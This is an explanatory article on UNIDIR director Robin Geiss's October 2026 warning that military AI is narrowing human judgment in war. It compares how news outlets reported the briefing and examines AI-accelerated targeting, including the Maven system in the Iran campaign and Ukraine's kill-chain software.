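# Robin Geiss's October 2026 warning that AI is crowding out human decisions in war

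## UNIDIR, its director and the basic terms

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, studies weapons and how states might limit them, and advises governments. On 20 October 2026 its director, the international lawyer Robin Geiss, told journalists at UN Headquarters in New York that artificial intelligence was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war. *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (Global Issues, 2026) reprints the UN's news story about the briefing.

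Armed forces use AI for command and control, intelligence analysis, drones, logistics, training and office work, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, a UNIDIR survey by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues. The survey notes that many of these uses involve neither weapons nor lethal force. Hardly anyone worries about software that predicts when a truck will break down; the dispute is about the steps closer to a strike, where software finds a possible target, recommends it to a person, or attacks it.

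### What UNIDIR is and who pays for it

UNIDIR grew out of a French initiative in the General Assembly, according to a short history by UNIDIR (2020). It opened in October 1980 as an interim arrangement inside the UN's training and research institute, as a 1984 UN document records, and now has its own statute. UNIDIR calls itself an "autonomous institution within the United Nations". In practice, the Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting a board of trustees, which also reviews the work plan and budget. Its fifteen members are mostly scholars and serving or former diplomats, and include nationals of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

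Under UNIDIR's statute, the director and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other authority outside the UN. The director drafts the work programme, hires the staff, accepts donations and may set up consultative bodies. These duties give the director no power over what a state does. States bind themselves, mainly by joining treaties, and UNIDIR has no vote in the bodies where they negotiate.

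The institute can present research to negotiators and bring them together. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists 175 events in 2025, with about 21,000 participants in person and online, and two briefings to the Security Council, one at an informal meeting on AI. The report also describes UNIDIR's work as technical adviser to a group of government experts on the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which states report their arms transfers. UNIDIR's research on small armed uncrewed boats led to a proposal to widen the register's scope, but governments decide whether to adopt such proposals.

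The institute's independence is weaker in its funding, nearly all of which was voluntary in 2025. Revenue that year was $12.7 million, down from $14.3 million in 2024. Of the 44 donors, the European Union and Germany gave about $2 million each, together over a third of the donations. All five permanent members of the Security Council gave small sums: $388,000 from the United Kingdom, $201,000 from France, $150,000 from the United States, $100,000 from Russia and $20,000 from China. UNIDIR also refunded about $300,000 to the United States that year. Microsoft gave $250,000, more than any permanent member except the United Kingdom.

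UNIDIR has so many donors that it would be hard for any one government to silence it by withholding money, but donors do have a say in what it studies. They tied 44 per cent of their 2025 money tightly to particular purposes and another 49 per cent loosely to research programmes, leaving 7 per cent for UNIDIR to spend as it liked. The security and technology programme, which handles AI, is the largest, with 20.5 of the institute's 77 posts. UNIDIR's board approved two budgets for 2026, a cautious one of $12.6 million and a hopeful one of $16.9 million. The institute's appeal page, *Funding and support*, lists the larger figure as the year's need. Because UNIDIR raises money for work on AI, it has some interest in people worrying about AI, which is one reason to check its director's claims against evidence from elsewhere.

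A grant from the UN's regular budget, about $786,000 in 2025, pays for the director and the executive officer, so the director's salary does not depend on whether donors agree with what Geiss says. UNIDIR has asked for an exemption from a 20 per cent cut that would reduce the grant to about $629,000, less than the roughly $719,000 the two posts cost in 2025.

In September 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed integrating UNIDIR into the Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Secretariat department that supports disarmament talks. He made the proposal in the United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025), a plan for reorganising the UN, and promised to preserve the institute's research independence. By July 2026 the language was vaguer. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), a report on the body that also serves as UNIDIR's board, refers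 to closer "strategic integration of efforts" with the Office, again with research independence preserved. A merger would probably affect what UNIDIR may publish less than how freely its director feels able to speak to the press.

### Robin Geiss

Geiss, who is German, took up the post in April 2021. UNIDIR's biography describes a career in international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Geiss was a professor at the University of Glasgow and directed its centre for international law and security, held a chair in international humanitarian law at the Geneva Academy, and taught as a visiting professor at Sciences Po in Paris. Geiss also worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as a legal adviser and as a delegate to the UN Human Rights Council. The ICRC promotes international humanitarian law and wants states to agree a treaty on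 autonomous weapons.

Geiss is a lawyer, so he speaks with most authority on what the law requires of people who use force. He has to rely on engineers, soldiers and experimenters for evidence of how well a given targeting system performs and how commanders use it under pressure.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition does not mention AI, and a weapon with a radar and a few fixed rules can meet it. States have not agreed on this definition, and its wording would decide which weapons a future agreement covers. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes long arguments over single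 words. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, because a broader wording might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could exclude some weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States have insisted on the word "lethal". Most states would drop it, since whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it.

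A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action, which a person then approves or rejects. Diplomatic talks centred on autonomous weapons until 2023, and SIPRI links the growing interest in decision support to reports of its use in Gaza and Ukraine. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a paper by a Canadian peace organisation for the UN Secretary-General, names two Israeli targeting tools, Lavender and Gospel, and explains that they count as decision support because a human must technically approve the targets. Arms Control Today (2026) uses the term more narrowly. It keeps "decision-support" for software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and lists the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026, under "automatic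 targeting systems". Both kinds of software fit the definition given here if a person still decides on each strike.

Human control is a person's practical ability to understand, direct, limit and stop a use of force. It comes in degrees, and the type of system does not fully determine the degree.

For decades, navies have had guns that defend warships against missiles, such as the American Phalanx. In automatic mode, the gun's radar picks up an approaching object, a computer checks the object's speed and course against preset criteria, and the gun fires. Nobody approves the shot, because the missile might arrive before a sailor could do so. This makes the gun an autonomous weapon by the definition above. The crew still has a good deal of control, because it decides when to switch to automatic mode, knows roughly what will set the gun off, and can shut it down.

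An officer might instead work from a screen on which software has ranked forty possible targets. This is decision support, because no weapon fires until the officer approves. An officer who has an hour for each target and access to the original footage controls the outcome by any reasonable standard. If the officer has only twenty seconds and a score, the approval may be little more than a keystroke, and the officer may understand less about the coming strike than the sailor does about the gun.

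A drone that completes its attack after losing its radio link is harder to classify. Suppose jamming cuts off the pilot in the last kilometre. If the pilot had already marked a particular truck and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, a person selected the target and the drone works much like an older guided missile. If the software instead searches the area and selects something that looks like a truck, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Someone on the ground could not tell the two flights apart, and in either case nobody can call the drone back.

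*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with drones that were entirely beyond their operators' control. Developers had trained the software to recognise fuel canisters. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians who were running for shelter, killing all of them. It seems that people chose the kind of object to attack and the software found the specific one, which would make these drones autonomous weapons. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, but accepts that the civilians were not the target.

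Geiss's phrase was about human decision-making, so it applies to the officer at the screen as well as the drone. Even the strictest ban on autonomous weapons would not affect decisions the officer makes in twenty seconds.

States also disagree about how much human control the law requires. Some have asked for "meaningful human control" over every use of an autonomous weapon. Others hold that the right kind of human involvement depends on the circumstances, so that a gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states in the Geneva talks accepted a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but the disagreement continued. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC maintain that existing law already requires such control, at least implicitly. The United States regards it as useful guidance on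 how to obey the law, but not as a legal duty in itself. India and Israel have asked whether the phrase would demand control at every stage, from design to use. If Austria is right, an army that fails to maintain such control is already breaking the law, whereas on the American view it breaks the law only if it also violates some other legal duty.

### The three rules of humanitarian law

Three rules of international humanitarian law come up in almost every argument about military AI.

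- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** attackers may not go ahead if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.

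A good image classifier can sometimes handle distinction, for example by recognising a tank. But a civilian who picks up a rifle may become a lawful target, and a soldier who surrenders stops being one, and a camera may not clearly show either change. Proportionality is harder still, because the attacker has to weigh two unlike things, future civilian harm and future military advantage. UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an explainer from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, warns that AI-enabled weapons may struggle with all three rules, above all in cities where fighters and civilians mix. Persi Paoli and colleagues also see a possible gain, since software that sets out a detailed proportionality assessment for a commander could improve compliance. Both can be right, because a machine that would apply the rule badly on its own might still help a person apply it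 well, provided the person has time to think about its output.

The states in the Geneva talks have at least accepted that humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

### Why October 2026 mattered

Geiss spoke on 20 October, while the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, was meeting in New York. A conference on autonomous weapons was due four weeks later under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that provides the framework for the Geneva talks. The First Committee decides by vote, so a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of a few powerful states, but the resolution is not binding. The CCW can produce binding rules, but it works by consensus, so a single state can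 block them. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, in which states had been drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons, had a three-year mandate that ended in 2026. Bruun and colleagues had pointed out that if the group failed, states could take the matter to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Geiss's warning could still reach delegates before they had to choose, and UNIDIR was due to open its own AI forum two days after he spoke.

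## What Geiss said and how it was reported

A transcript or UN Web TV recording of the briefing is hard to find, so Geiss's words have to come from news reports. Two organisations seem to have reported them first-hand. UN News, the UN's own news service, wrote the English story that Global Issues reprinted. Lederer's *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) covered the briefing for the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and ABC News was among the outlets that ran it. Radio Santa Fe's *La ONU alerta sobre el riesgo de una guerra dirigida por máquinas* (2026) is a longer text in Spanish, which the Colombian station credits to the UN.

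According to all the accounts, Geiss said that military AI is speeding up decisions and leaving people less room to make them, and that governments have begun to worry about it. The accounts differ on how close he thinks fully autonomous killing is and exactly what UNIDIR was launching that week.

### The claims one by one

The headline phrase comes from a partial quotation. In the UN News story, Geiss warned that AI was increasingly "on track to crowding out human decision-making", and the reporter added "in the sector". That wording leaves unclear whether Geiss meant military decisions in general or only decisions to use force. Geiss described a trend, with the words "on track to", and did not say that machines had already taken over.

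Lederer quoted a different sentence: "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain". The Spanish text appears to have a longer version of the same sentence, in which decision cycles are getting shorter and approaching the speed of machines. Because AP and a UN text both quote it directly, it is the best-attested part of the warning, and it would be fairer to judge Geiss by it than by the headline.

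The two phrases describe different changes. Suppose a headquarters that used to approve ten strikes a day starts approving a hundred with the same staff. Human decisions there haven't been crowded out, since people make ten times as many, but each decision gets a tenth of the time. Another headquarters might let software shoot down incoming drones without approval and leave everything else as it was. People there would make fewer decisions but have as much time for each as before. Geiss seems to have had both changes in mind, but evidence that one is happening doesn't show that the other is.

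UN News reports that armed forces now use AI to analyse intelligence, identify targets, operate drones and orchestrate cyberattacks. The Spanish text has nearly the same list and adds that AI plays a part in almost every stage of military operations. In UN News's paraphrase, Geiss went further and said that AI's growing role comes at the expense of human judgment. That does not follow from the list alone, which few people would dispute. Software that sorts a day's satellite images in an hour might give an analyst the rest of the day to think about the few that matter, but it might also lead the analyst's commander to ask for ten times as many images.

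UN News reports that AI shortens the time between identifying a target and striking it, and lets forces engage an unprecedented number of targets each day. The reporter does not quote Geiss on these points, cite a figure or name an army, but the claims probably reflect what Geiss said. They are the easiest part of the warning to check, because they concern hours and numbers of strikes.

The words "including in the nuclear domain" are Geiss's own, but the reports do not identify a country or a system. In the AP story on ABC News, Geiss named early warning systems, information gathering and reconnaissance as areas that AI is creeping into. If Geiss meant nuclear early warning, the concern would be about the information a leader receives before deciding. A president could keep the sole power to order a launch but have only minutes to decide, using information that software had already filtered.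 The AP story does not make clear which systems Geiss meant, and it links the words "early warning systems" to an article about cameras that detect wildfires.

Geiss also warned, according to UN News, that many of these systems are opaque and that they raise the risk of error, miscalculation and "unintended escalation". The story doesn't give the steps from opacity to escalation, but presumably they are something like this. An officer cannot see why the software flagged a convoy as hostile, so is less likely to catch a mistake. The officer's side strikes the wrong convoy, and the other side takes the strike for a deliberate provocation and retaliates. Escalation could be avoided if the officer has a second source or the other side recognises the strike as an accident. Opacity also makes errors harder to catch, not more frequent, and an opaque system could still make fewer of them than a tired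 analyst.

It is less certain that Geiss complained about the concentration of power. The writer of the Spanish text says that a small number of states and private companies shape technologies that affect the security of the whole planet, while traditional arms control has not adapted. The writer does not attribute this claim to Geiss, and UN News leaves it out of the English story. In the AP story, Geiss makes a narrower point about industry, which is a reason to talk to companies about engineering regardless of who holds the power: choices in design and development "determine whether AI-enabled military capabilities are ultimately reliable".

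The reports differ on the timing of armed groups' use of AI. UN News quotes Geiss as saying that non-state actors will find it easier to mount sophisticated operations as AI tools become easier to use. AP's story says such groups are already using AI to support planning, execution and logistics, and the Spanish text says the same, citing unnamed research. The versions are compatible, since a group that uses a chatbot to plan a supply route today may do something more sophisticated later. This worry is separate from the one in the headline, because an armed group that plans better with AI is more dangerous even though its members still make the decisions.

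Geiss was more hopeful about politics. He called geopolitical competition and tensions "serious obstacles" to regulation, but told the journalists that concerns about AI were "already transcending geopolitical blocs". As an example, he cited an American offer to China in September to exchange warnings about AI incidents. He also said that the Secretary-General's appeals for a treaty on autonomous weapons were increasingly resonating. Neither development shows that countries have reached an agreement or how many would vote for a treaty. Geiss also had reason to sound optimistic, since he was about to open a forum that would be of little use if rival powers stayed away.

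Geiss told the journalists that all five major nuclear powers had funded UNIDIR's new Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which runs the forum. This is some evidence that none of them objects to the Centre, but only weak evidence that they share his worries, since each gave UNIDIR little in 2025.

Geiss's most careful statement appears in AP's story but in neither of the UN texts. He said it is hard to assess how close the world is to machines acting outside human control, because AI is entering so many areas at once, and that the moment when people are "really losing control" is difficult to identify. He added that this uncertainty "is the issue we're trying to resolve here". It weakens the warning in one respect, because nobody can measure how near that point is without knowing where it is. But it is also a reason to take the warning seriously, because an army could pass the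 point without noticing.

### Killer robots, and other differences between the versions

The versions differ most on fully autonomous weapons. According to the Spanish text, Geiss said that the danger comes from a change in military operations that is already under way, as well as from the arrival of fully autonomous killer robots. But Radio Santa Fe put "fully autonomous killers" in its headline.

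Ten days later, *Onu, l'intelligenza artificiale avanza negli arsenali* (Pace, 2026), an article on the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, reported Geiss as saying that machine-led war is coming ever closer and that we are not far from using fully autonomous robots able to target and kill human beings. Only the first half of that sentence is in quotation marks. In the Spanish text, Geiss follows the same quoted words by asking whether people are going to let machines select and kill human beings. That question, or the remark about killer robots, seems to have become a prediction in the Italian version.

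Other sentences in Pace's article match the Spanish text so closely that the two probably share a source. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with AP's report that Geiss found it hard to say how close the world was to losing control. Without a recording, it is impossible to rule out that Geiss made the forecast, but the evidence suggests he did not.

The table compares the two UN texts with the Italian article.

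| Point | Global Issues (UN News, English) | Radio Santa Fe (credited to the UN, Spanish) | Pace (Italian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is "crowding out" human decisions | Direct quotation | Not there | Not there |
| Less room for human judgment | Paraphrase | Direct quotation | Paraphrase |
| Machines killing people | A question: "target and kill" | A question: "select and kill" | A forecast, outside quotation marks |
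| Opaque systems and escalation | Paraphrase of Geiss | The writer's own words | Quotation from "the UN" |
| Power in the hands of few states and firms | Not there | The writer's own words | In quotation marks, no named speaker |
| Armed groups | Mainly a future risk | Already using AI | Not there |
| Industry guidelines | Part of the forum | A separate project | Separate from the forum |

The rows on escalation and on power show how a reporter's summary can become a quotation as it is repeated. Both claims are the reporter's summary in the Spanish version, but the Italian version puts them in quotation marks, and a reader would reasonably take them for official UN statements.

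The small difference between "target" and "select" has some effect on what Geiss was asking. The Spanish verb, "select", is the one in the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. "Target" is broader, so the question can also cover some decision-support systems, such as software that only proposes names to an officer. Geiss probably said "target", and "select" was probably the translator's word, because AP and UN News both quote Geiss in English and UNIDIR's website uses "target" in an almost identical question.

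UN News narrows Geiss's warning in a different way. Right after his question, its story mentions that Secretary-General António Guterres has urged everyone not to cross this "moral red line". The phrase goes back at least to August, when he and the ICRC president, Mirjana Spoljaric, used it in a joint appeal, which Keaten (2026) reported for AP in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. They were referring to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Most of what Geiss described in October, such as faster decisions and AI in intelligence work, could happen without crossing that line. A reader of the English story could easily think the whole briefing was about killer robots.

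Reports also differed on what UNIDIR was launching. UN News says the new forum will focus on the guidelines for industry, a lexicon of AI security terms and the work on armed groups. The Spanish text describes these as projects separate from the forum. The UN human rights office is a partner in the industry guidelines, Austria and the UN's training institute are partners in the work on armed groups, and Switzerland and Pakistan are to help open the forum. AP also treats the industry and armed-groups projects as separate from the forum.

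The Spanish version is more likely to be right. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a web page about the industry project, dates from January, almost nine months before the forum opened. Some of the confusion may have come from the briefing, since Lederer found Geiss "vague" about what the forum would do.

UN News and AP also differ on how new the forum is. According to UN News, Geiss called it the first and only such forum "within the UN system", meaning one that includes companies, researchers and civil society alongside states. AP left out "within the UN system" and described it as the first international forum for key players on the issue. That is too strong, because states have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, and UNIDIR itself presents the Centre as a way to keep discussion going between existing summits and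 UN processes.

The headline of AP's French version, *Une nouvelle initiative de l'ONU contre les utilisations militaires de l'IA* (Associated Press, 2026), describes the initiative as "against" military uses of AI. But nothing UNIDIR announced would stop an army from using AI, and the guidelines for companies are voluntary.

### How many reporters were in the room

At least seven outlets carried reports of the briefing, but AP appears to be the only news organisation outside the UN that did its own reporting. ABC News and the Winnipeg Free Press ran Lederer's AP story in English, and the Quebec site Noovo Info ran it in French. The other four outlets drew on UN text. Global Issues reprinted UN News's English story in full, and Radio Santa Fe published the Spanish one with a credit. The German financial news agency dpa-AFX reused UN News's headline and opening sentence for an English item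 on FinanzNachrichten. Blitz Quotidiano attributed several statements to the UN without saying where it found them. There may well be other reports, for example in Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese.

The seven outlets provide about two independent accounts of the briefing's wording. One comes from UN News, which is part of the UN, UNIDIR's parent organisation. There is no reason to think UN News misquoted Geiss, and its texts mostly agree with AP's where they overlap. But neither UN text includes a comment from an army, an arms manufacturer or anyone who doubts the warning. Both also omit AP's scepticism about the forum and Geiss's own doubts about when control is lost, so the outlets that relied on UN text reported a more confident warning than AP did.

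### What Geiss had said before

Much of the briefing resembled a lecture Geiss gave at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 30 June, which Yang (2026) covered for the South China Morning Post in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. "Machine warfare is coming," Geiss told the audience, warning that autonomous weapons and an unprecedented increase in the pace of battle were reshaping military operations. His October line about machine-led war coming ever closer, which survives in Spanish and Italian, is nearly the same. At Tsinghua he also described AI as "destabilising the entire system" at a time when the great powers were not talking enough about nuclear weapons.

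The question about killing was probably not new either. The Centre's page on UNIDIR's website has a quotation from Geiss that ends "are we going to let machines target and kill humans?" In October he said "human beings" instead of "humans". UNIDIR published the page on 17 June and edited it on 13 October, a week before the briefing. The quotation was there by 11 November, so UNIDIR could have added it after the briefing made the question prominent, but that seems unlikely.

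Geiss was milder in a statement for a UNIDIR conference in June. According to UNIDIR, he said that the pace of technological change was "outstripping many existing governance frameworks" and that the challenge was how to shape AI's influence on peace and security.

The obvious reason for holding a press conference on 20 October was that UNIDIR had a forum to open on the 22nd. Neither UN text links the claim about human decisions to a new study, a new weapon or a particular incident, so these reports give no reason to think that armies had just changed how they use AI. The timing does not make the warning less likely to be true.

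In his Tsinghua lecture in Beijing, Geiss conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate. At the October briefing in New York, he stressed that Guterres's calls for a treaty were gaining support. The two statements are consistent, because Guterres wants a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which would cover much less than a convention on all military AI, and a proposal can gain support for years without becoming law. Still, someone who heard only the briefing would get a more optimistic picture of the prospects for an agreement.

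Geiss also told the Tsinghua audience that countries broadly agreed on some principles: humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, people must keep control over the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. Less than four months later, he warned that room for human judgment was shrinking even in the nuclear domain. Armed forces may be moving away from a principle their governments accept, in which case the governments need to keep their promise. Or the principle may be narrower than it sounds, so that a government can promise to keep AI away from the launch order and still use it to interpret radar data. Governments would then need to make a wider promise.

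In the Beijing lecture, Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He said he wished the United States and China would take this up between them. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army who spoke at the same event, also wanted the two countries to lead in making rules, without waiting for Europe. A moratorium would address the difficulty Geiss raised in October, that nobody can say at which point people lose control, because scientists would have to name some of those points in advance. Neither UN account of the October briefing mentions a moratorium. Geiss may have left it out because he was about to host governments that would never accept one, or he may have raised it and the UN's writers left it out.

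## How AI shortens the time between finding a target and striking it

Armed forces use the terms "targeting cycle" and "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence writes in *What is the kill chain*, an explainer for the public, that when people coordinated artillery by hand, they took 15 to 20 minutes, sometimes longer, to open fire after spotting a target. The ministry now considers that far too slow, because the target can move or hide in that time. Speed also protects the attacker's own side. If an enemy rocket launcher fires and drives off within ten minutes, an army that needs fifteen to strike back will miss it, and the launcher can fire again.

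### What the software does at each step

The ministry divides the cycle into six steps. The table uses eight, because the software does a different job in each.

| Step | What the software takes in | What it puts out | What people used to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted messages, phone locations | One shared map | Consult separate systems and copy results between them |
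| Detect | Images and video | Marks around objects or changes that deserve a look | Watch the footage |
| Identify | The marked object and any records linked to it | A label, often with a score | Compare sources and write a judgment |
| Prioritise | Identified targets and the commander's criteria | A ranked list | Argue over a list in a meeting |
| Choose a weapon | The target's type and position, nearby units, available munitions | A proposed unit, weapon and direction of attack | Match targets to units by hand |
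| Approve | The file on the target and the proposed strike | A screen on which to accept or reject it | Decide, often with a lawyer's advice |
| Strike | Coordinates or, in a self-guiding weapon, the camera picture | Steering commands | Aim, or steer the weapon to the end |
| Assess | Images and reports from after the strike | A damage estimate and a revised target list | Compare pictures from before and after |

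People still do much of the work in the last column, and the Ukrainian ministry says that AI shortens the steps without replacing any of them.

At the collection step, the software mostly saves people from copying data by hand. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the American armed forces, draws on more than 150 kinds of sensor and on social media posts, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and now look at one, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. People give up little judgment when they stop retyping coordinates, and they avoid typing errors that can kill. But an officer with nine systems open might notice a conflict between two of them that a merged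 map can hide.

Ukraine uses detection software called Avengers, which analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry says that the software identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time, and that AI can cut the time analysts spend searching images by up to 90 per cent. The ministry gives no rate of false alarms, so its figures don't show how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank.

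A person is much harder to identify as a target than a tank, because membership of an armed group rarely shows in a picture and software has to infer it from records. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional man called Christo through such a system. His phone sends a text message from an area that an army is watching, and the software's translation includes the words "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Another program has used Christo's social media posts, contacts and movements to rate his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score.

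Airwars's story shows how errors can build on each other. The translation sets off an emergency procedure that leaves the analyst three minutes, which is not enough time to check the translation. Airwars wrote the story as a criticism, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen, although Airwars says advanced militaries use the technology in it.

In late 2024, Klare reports, Maven was connected to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets, such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. The ranking determines which targets an officer sees before the shift ends. Maven also picks out the unit best placed to strike and suggests munitions. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government has recruited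 OpenAI and other companies to take over.

After a strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. That lets an army hit a damaged launcher again before its crew repairs it. But if a report is wrong and the launcher was already destroyed, the site still goes back on the list, and by then the people there may be rescuers.

Approval is the step armed forces most insist on keeping for people. The Ukrainian ministry says the final decision to engage remains with a human. David Deptula, a retired American general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. This distinction is useful, but it leaves out much of what worries Geiss, because software could stay in a supporting role at all eight steps and still leave the person who approves the strike with very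 little to decide.

### Three ways to lose judgment while a person still approves

Software saves time mostly before an officer approves the strike, and the commander can choose how to use the time saved. Suppose a strike used to take twenty minutes, including four for the officer's review, and software cuts the other sixteen to two. The commander could give the officer ten minutes and still strike in twelve, which would be both faster and more careful. Or the commander could leave the review at four minutes, or cut it to one and look for more targets. An enemy who moves every five minutes might force the commander to keep the review short, but the software doesn't.

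People can lose judgment when they have less time for each decision. Christo's analyst had a single case, but only three minutes for it.

An officer may also have more decisions to make. One who spends five minutes on each case can get through 96 in eight hours. The last case gets the same five minutes as the first, but by then the officer is much more tired and may be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

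The third is for software to choose the options. An officer might have an hour for each of five targets and never learn about a sixth, or about evidence that the software left out of the file. More time would not help much unless the officer could look at the original material and ask for alternatives, including not striking.

An example with invented figures shows how review time shrinks as software proposes more targets. Ten reviewers on an eight-hour shift have a total of 4,800 minutes. If the software proposes 1,000 targets, they can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each. If it proposes 5,000, they can spend about 58 seconds on each. These figures assume that nobody takes a break, and the times halve if two reviewers have to look at every target. To give all 5,000 targets 4.8 minutes each, the headquarters would need fifty reviewers.

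Now suppose that 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, and that reviewers catch four-fifths of the mistakes when they have 4.8 minutes but only half when they have less than one. They would miss 10 of the 50 mistakes in 1,000 proposals at the slower pace, and 125 of the 250 mistakes in 5,000 proposals at the faster pace. To bring that back down to 10, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The headquarters could therefore strike more wrong targets than before even if the software became much more accurate.

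A sensible headquarters would spend less time on the weakest proposals. Reviewers could reject each of the 4,000 weakest in fifteen seconds, leaving 3.8 minutes for each of the others. Hasty rejections are safer for civilians than hasty approvals, but a launcher that a reviewer wrongly rejects may later kill soldiers on the reviewer's own side. Reviewers would also have to rely on the software to identify the 4,000 weakest proposals.

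Figures for actual review times are scarce. *Project Maven*, an article on a personal website, cites an American targeting officer's estimate that one analyst can process about 80 potential targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The estimate is second-hand, and processing a potential target is not the same as approving a strike. If it is roughly right, analysts already reviewed potential targets only briefly before AI arrived. The article also says a targeting cell of 20 people now does work that used to take 2,000, but that figure seems to come from exercises, not war.

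### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. That is an average of about 342 a day, with more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The United States had been using AI to help find targets for years, but *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the scale and pace in Iran were new.

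It is harder to say how much of that pace came from Maven. Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office and so has a reason to praise its work, told a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike the 13,000 targets, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* summarises an article in which three people familiar with the system said it helped find and rank targets in real time. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September, though many of them probably never choose a target. In these accounts, officials do not say how many targets the software proposed, how many of them officers rejected, or how long the officers took to decide.

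Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI had compressed processes that took hours or days into seconds. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* restates this as compressing "targeting decisions" from days into seconds, which is a more alarming claim. Klare quotes Cooper as saying that the tools sift data in seconds "so our leaders can cut through the noise". Officers may still take longer than that to decide, although the faster search allows a commander to ask for decisions in seconds.

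The number of strikes doesn't show whether people had enough time to review each target either. At 342 targets a day, the ten hypothetical reviewers would have 14 minutes for each, and the American military could assign far more than ten people. Many of the first day's targets were probably on American lists long before the war, so officers could have examined them without hurrying. But officers must have looked at more targets than they struck. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, estimated that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. At that rate it would have struck at least 19,000 in 38 days, so the estimate is either too high or describes only the busiest days.

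On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary American assessment, intelligence maps did not show that it had been converted to civilian use. Klare also writes that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

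A force that strikes a thousand targets in a day acts on a great many database entries, so more of the wrong ones can lead to strikes. An old map could have misled officers in any war, but at this pace analysts are less likely to have time to look at a recent photograph and notice a playground at the site.

Some of the gains from speed in Iran came from warning pilots sooner rather than from choosing targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the American air force officer Patricia Brennan, cites the head of the Air Force's special operations command, who said that AI had cut the time it took threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is about the best case for military AI, because a pilot who hears of a missile battery in time can turn away, and a false warning only wastes some fuel.

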